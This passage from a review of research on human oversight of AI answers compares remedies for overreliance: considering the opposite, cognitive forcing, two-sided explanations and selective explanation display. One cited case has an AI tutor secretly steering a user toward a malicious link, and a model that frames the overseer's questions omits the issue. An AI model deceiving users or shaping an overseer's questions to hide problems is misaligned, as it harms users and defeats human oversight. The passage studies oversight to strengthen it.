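Hiding the model's answer remains untested, because the paper's accounts of what people saw conflict. According to its results section, participants didn't see the model's answers to the smaller questions, but according to its methods section and its description of the interface, they did. The model also wrote the final answer, so the scores don't measure the person's judgement alone.

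The method worked best on questions that combine several facts someone can look up separately. It failed at detecting deception, where people working alone reached the right majority verdict on 9 of 17 conversations but got none right when the task was split. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a user click on a malicious link. The model divided the case into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI that writes an overseer's questions can hide a problem by leaving it out of them.

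### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy for confirmatory asymmetry, considering the opposite, comes from research on belief. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students preferred whichever study supported their own view of the death penalty. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had produced the opposite results.

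Telling participants to be unbiased didn't help, but telling them to consider the opposite removed their preference for the study that agreed with them and stopped the two sides from moving further apart. This suggests that the awareness Article 14 of the AI Act calls for may help little unless overseers also have a specific way to check their own judgement.

An overseer who had calculated a perimeter of 30 cm could ask of each line in a trace, "Would I accept this if the trace ended in 32?" This should make her stricter with traces that agree with her and more lenient with traces that don't. The model doesn't supply the opposing case, as it would in a two-sided explanation, so a fluent but false one can't mislead her.

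None of the experiments on AI advice described so far tested this instruction. Buçinca and colleagues had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click a button to see it, but didn't ask them why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) nevertheless credits them with showing that people rely less on AI when they have to consider this.

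### Showing explanations selectively

If explanations help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong, a system could show them only when they are likely to help. Khanna and colleagues simulated two such policies using their results from medical students, but did not test either policy on participants. Showing an explanation only when the AI's confidence is in its top 15% would achieve an estimated 70% of the greatest possible benefit. Showing explanations only to less competent doctors would achieve an estimated 75%, compared with 52% for always showing them.

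Khanna and colleagues' estimates need checking. They value universal explanation at $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million diagnoses, a 3.3-point gain in accuracy and $11,000 per error, but those inputs give about $182 billion, 100 times the published figure. Their "greatest possible benefit" also appears to be 6.3 points, which is the gain when the AI is right. Since the AI is right only 73% of the time, even explaining only in those cases would gain about 4.6 points on average. The policy based on competence reportedly gains 4.7 points, more than that maximum, without any information about when the AI is right.

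The policy based on confidence depends on the AI reporting higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Calibration means that answers given with 77% confidence are right 77% of the time. An AI that is right 77% of the time and reports 77% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to explain.

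Xu and colleagues measured how well confidence separates GPT-5-mini's right answers from its wrong ones. On 191 difficult questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On 306 conversations that might involve deception, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Selective display would therefore fail on detecting deception, a task where oversight matters a great deal.

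Overseers would also notice when an explanation was missing. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta gave no explanation. Under selective display, an explanation would become a sign of confidence, so people might trust the explained answers even more than in the experiment the simulation was based on.

### What the remedies cost

The largest drawback may be false alarms. This drawback is hard to see in the experiments because the AI is wrong so often in them. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 answers and ten are wrong. If the rates from the meal experiment applied, forcing would make her reject about 50 more right answers for every one or two extra errors she caught. At the rates Si and colleagues found, replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones would add about 139 false alarms and catch two more errors. These rates would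 probably change when errors are rare.

Time is easier to measure. Participants in Si and colleagues' study spent 2.5 minutes on each claim when they read passages and one minute when they read an explanation. On the jar questions in Bo and colleagues' study, the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first answer was nearly twice as high for people given implied answers as for people given ordinary advice.

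The evidence that these methods annoy people is weaker than some summaries suggest. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they didn't like or trust them significantly less. In Bo and colleagues' study, highlighting significantly lowered people's ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness, while the disclaimer lowered only the helpfulness ratings.

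Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", how much someone enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. But the two groups benefited similarly (21 and 17 points) on the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient to replace. Forcing may get most people to notice a problem but only some to solve it.

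### Matching remedies to causes

If explanations make overseers more willing to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, a forced delay or a two-sided explanation can make overseers more cautious again. Leaving out the explanation might do the same with less effort. None of these methods gives overseers much new information about which answers are wrong.

When errors are hard to see, an overseer needs something to check the answer against, such as sources, original passages, or a display that makes the steps of a trace easier to follow. A delay helps little if she wouldn't recognise the mistake however long she looked.

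One way to reduce motivated asymmetry would be to change what the overseer stands to gain. If she wants an answer to be right because rejecting it means redoing the work, someone else could do that work. If she chose the model, a colleague with no stake in it could check its answers. Researchers haven't tested either change as a remedy for the effect of explanations.

Confirmatory asymmetry is the hardest to address with these methods. Making overseers answer before they see the advice gives them a belief to defend, and the veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely revised their findings. Bo and colleagues excluded every case in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so their results can't show whether any of the remedies would help people catch a mistake shared by the person and the advice.

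A warning could worsen an overseer's judgement when the AI disagrees with her. In the proposed experiment, the overseer with confirmatory asymmetry starts 70% sure of her own answer. She gives the AI's answer a probability of 91% when it agrees with hers and 51% when it doesn't, instead of the correct 87.5% and 56%. A disclaimer that cuts both of her weights by 0.4 lowers the first figure to 86%, which is about right, but it lowers the second to 40%, so she now keeps her own answer when the evidence favours the AI's.
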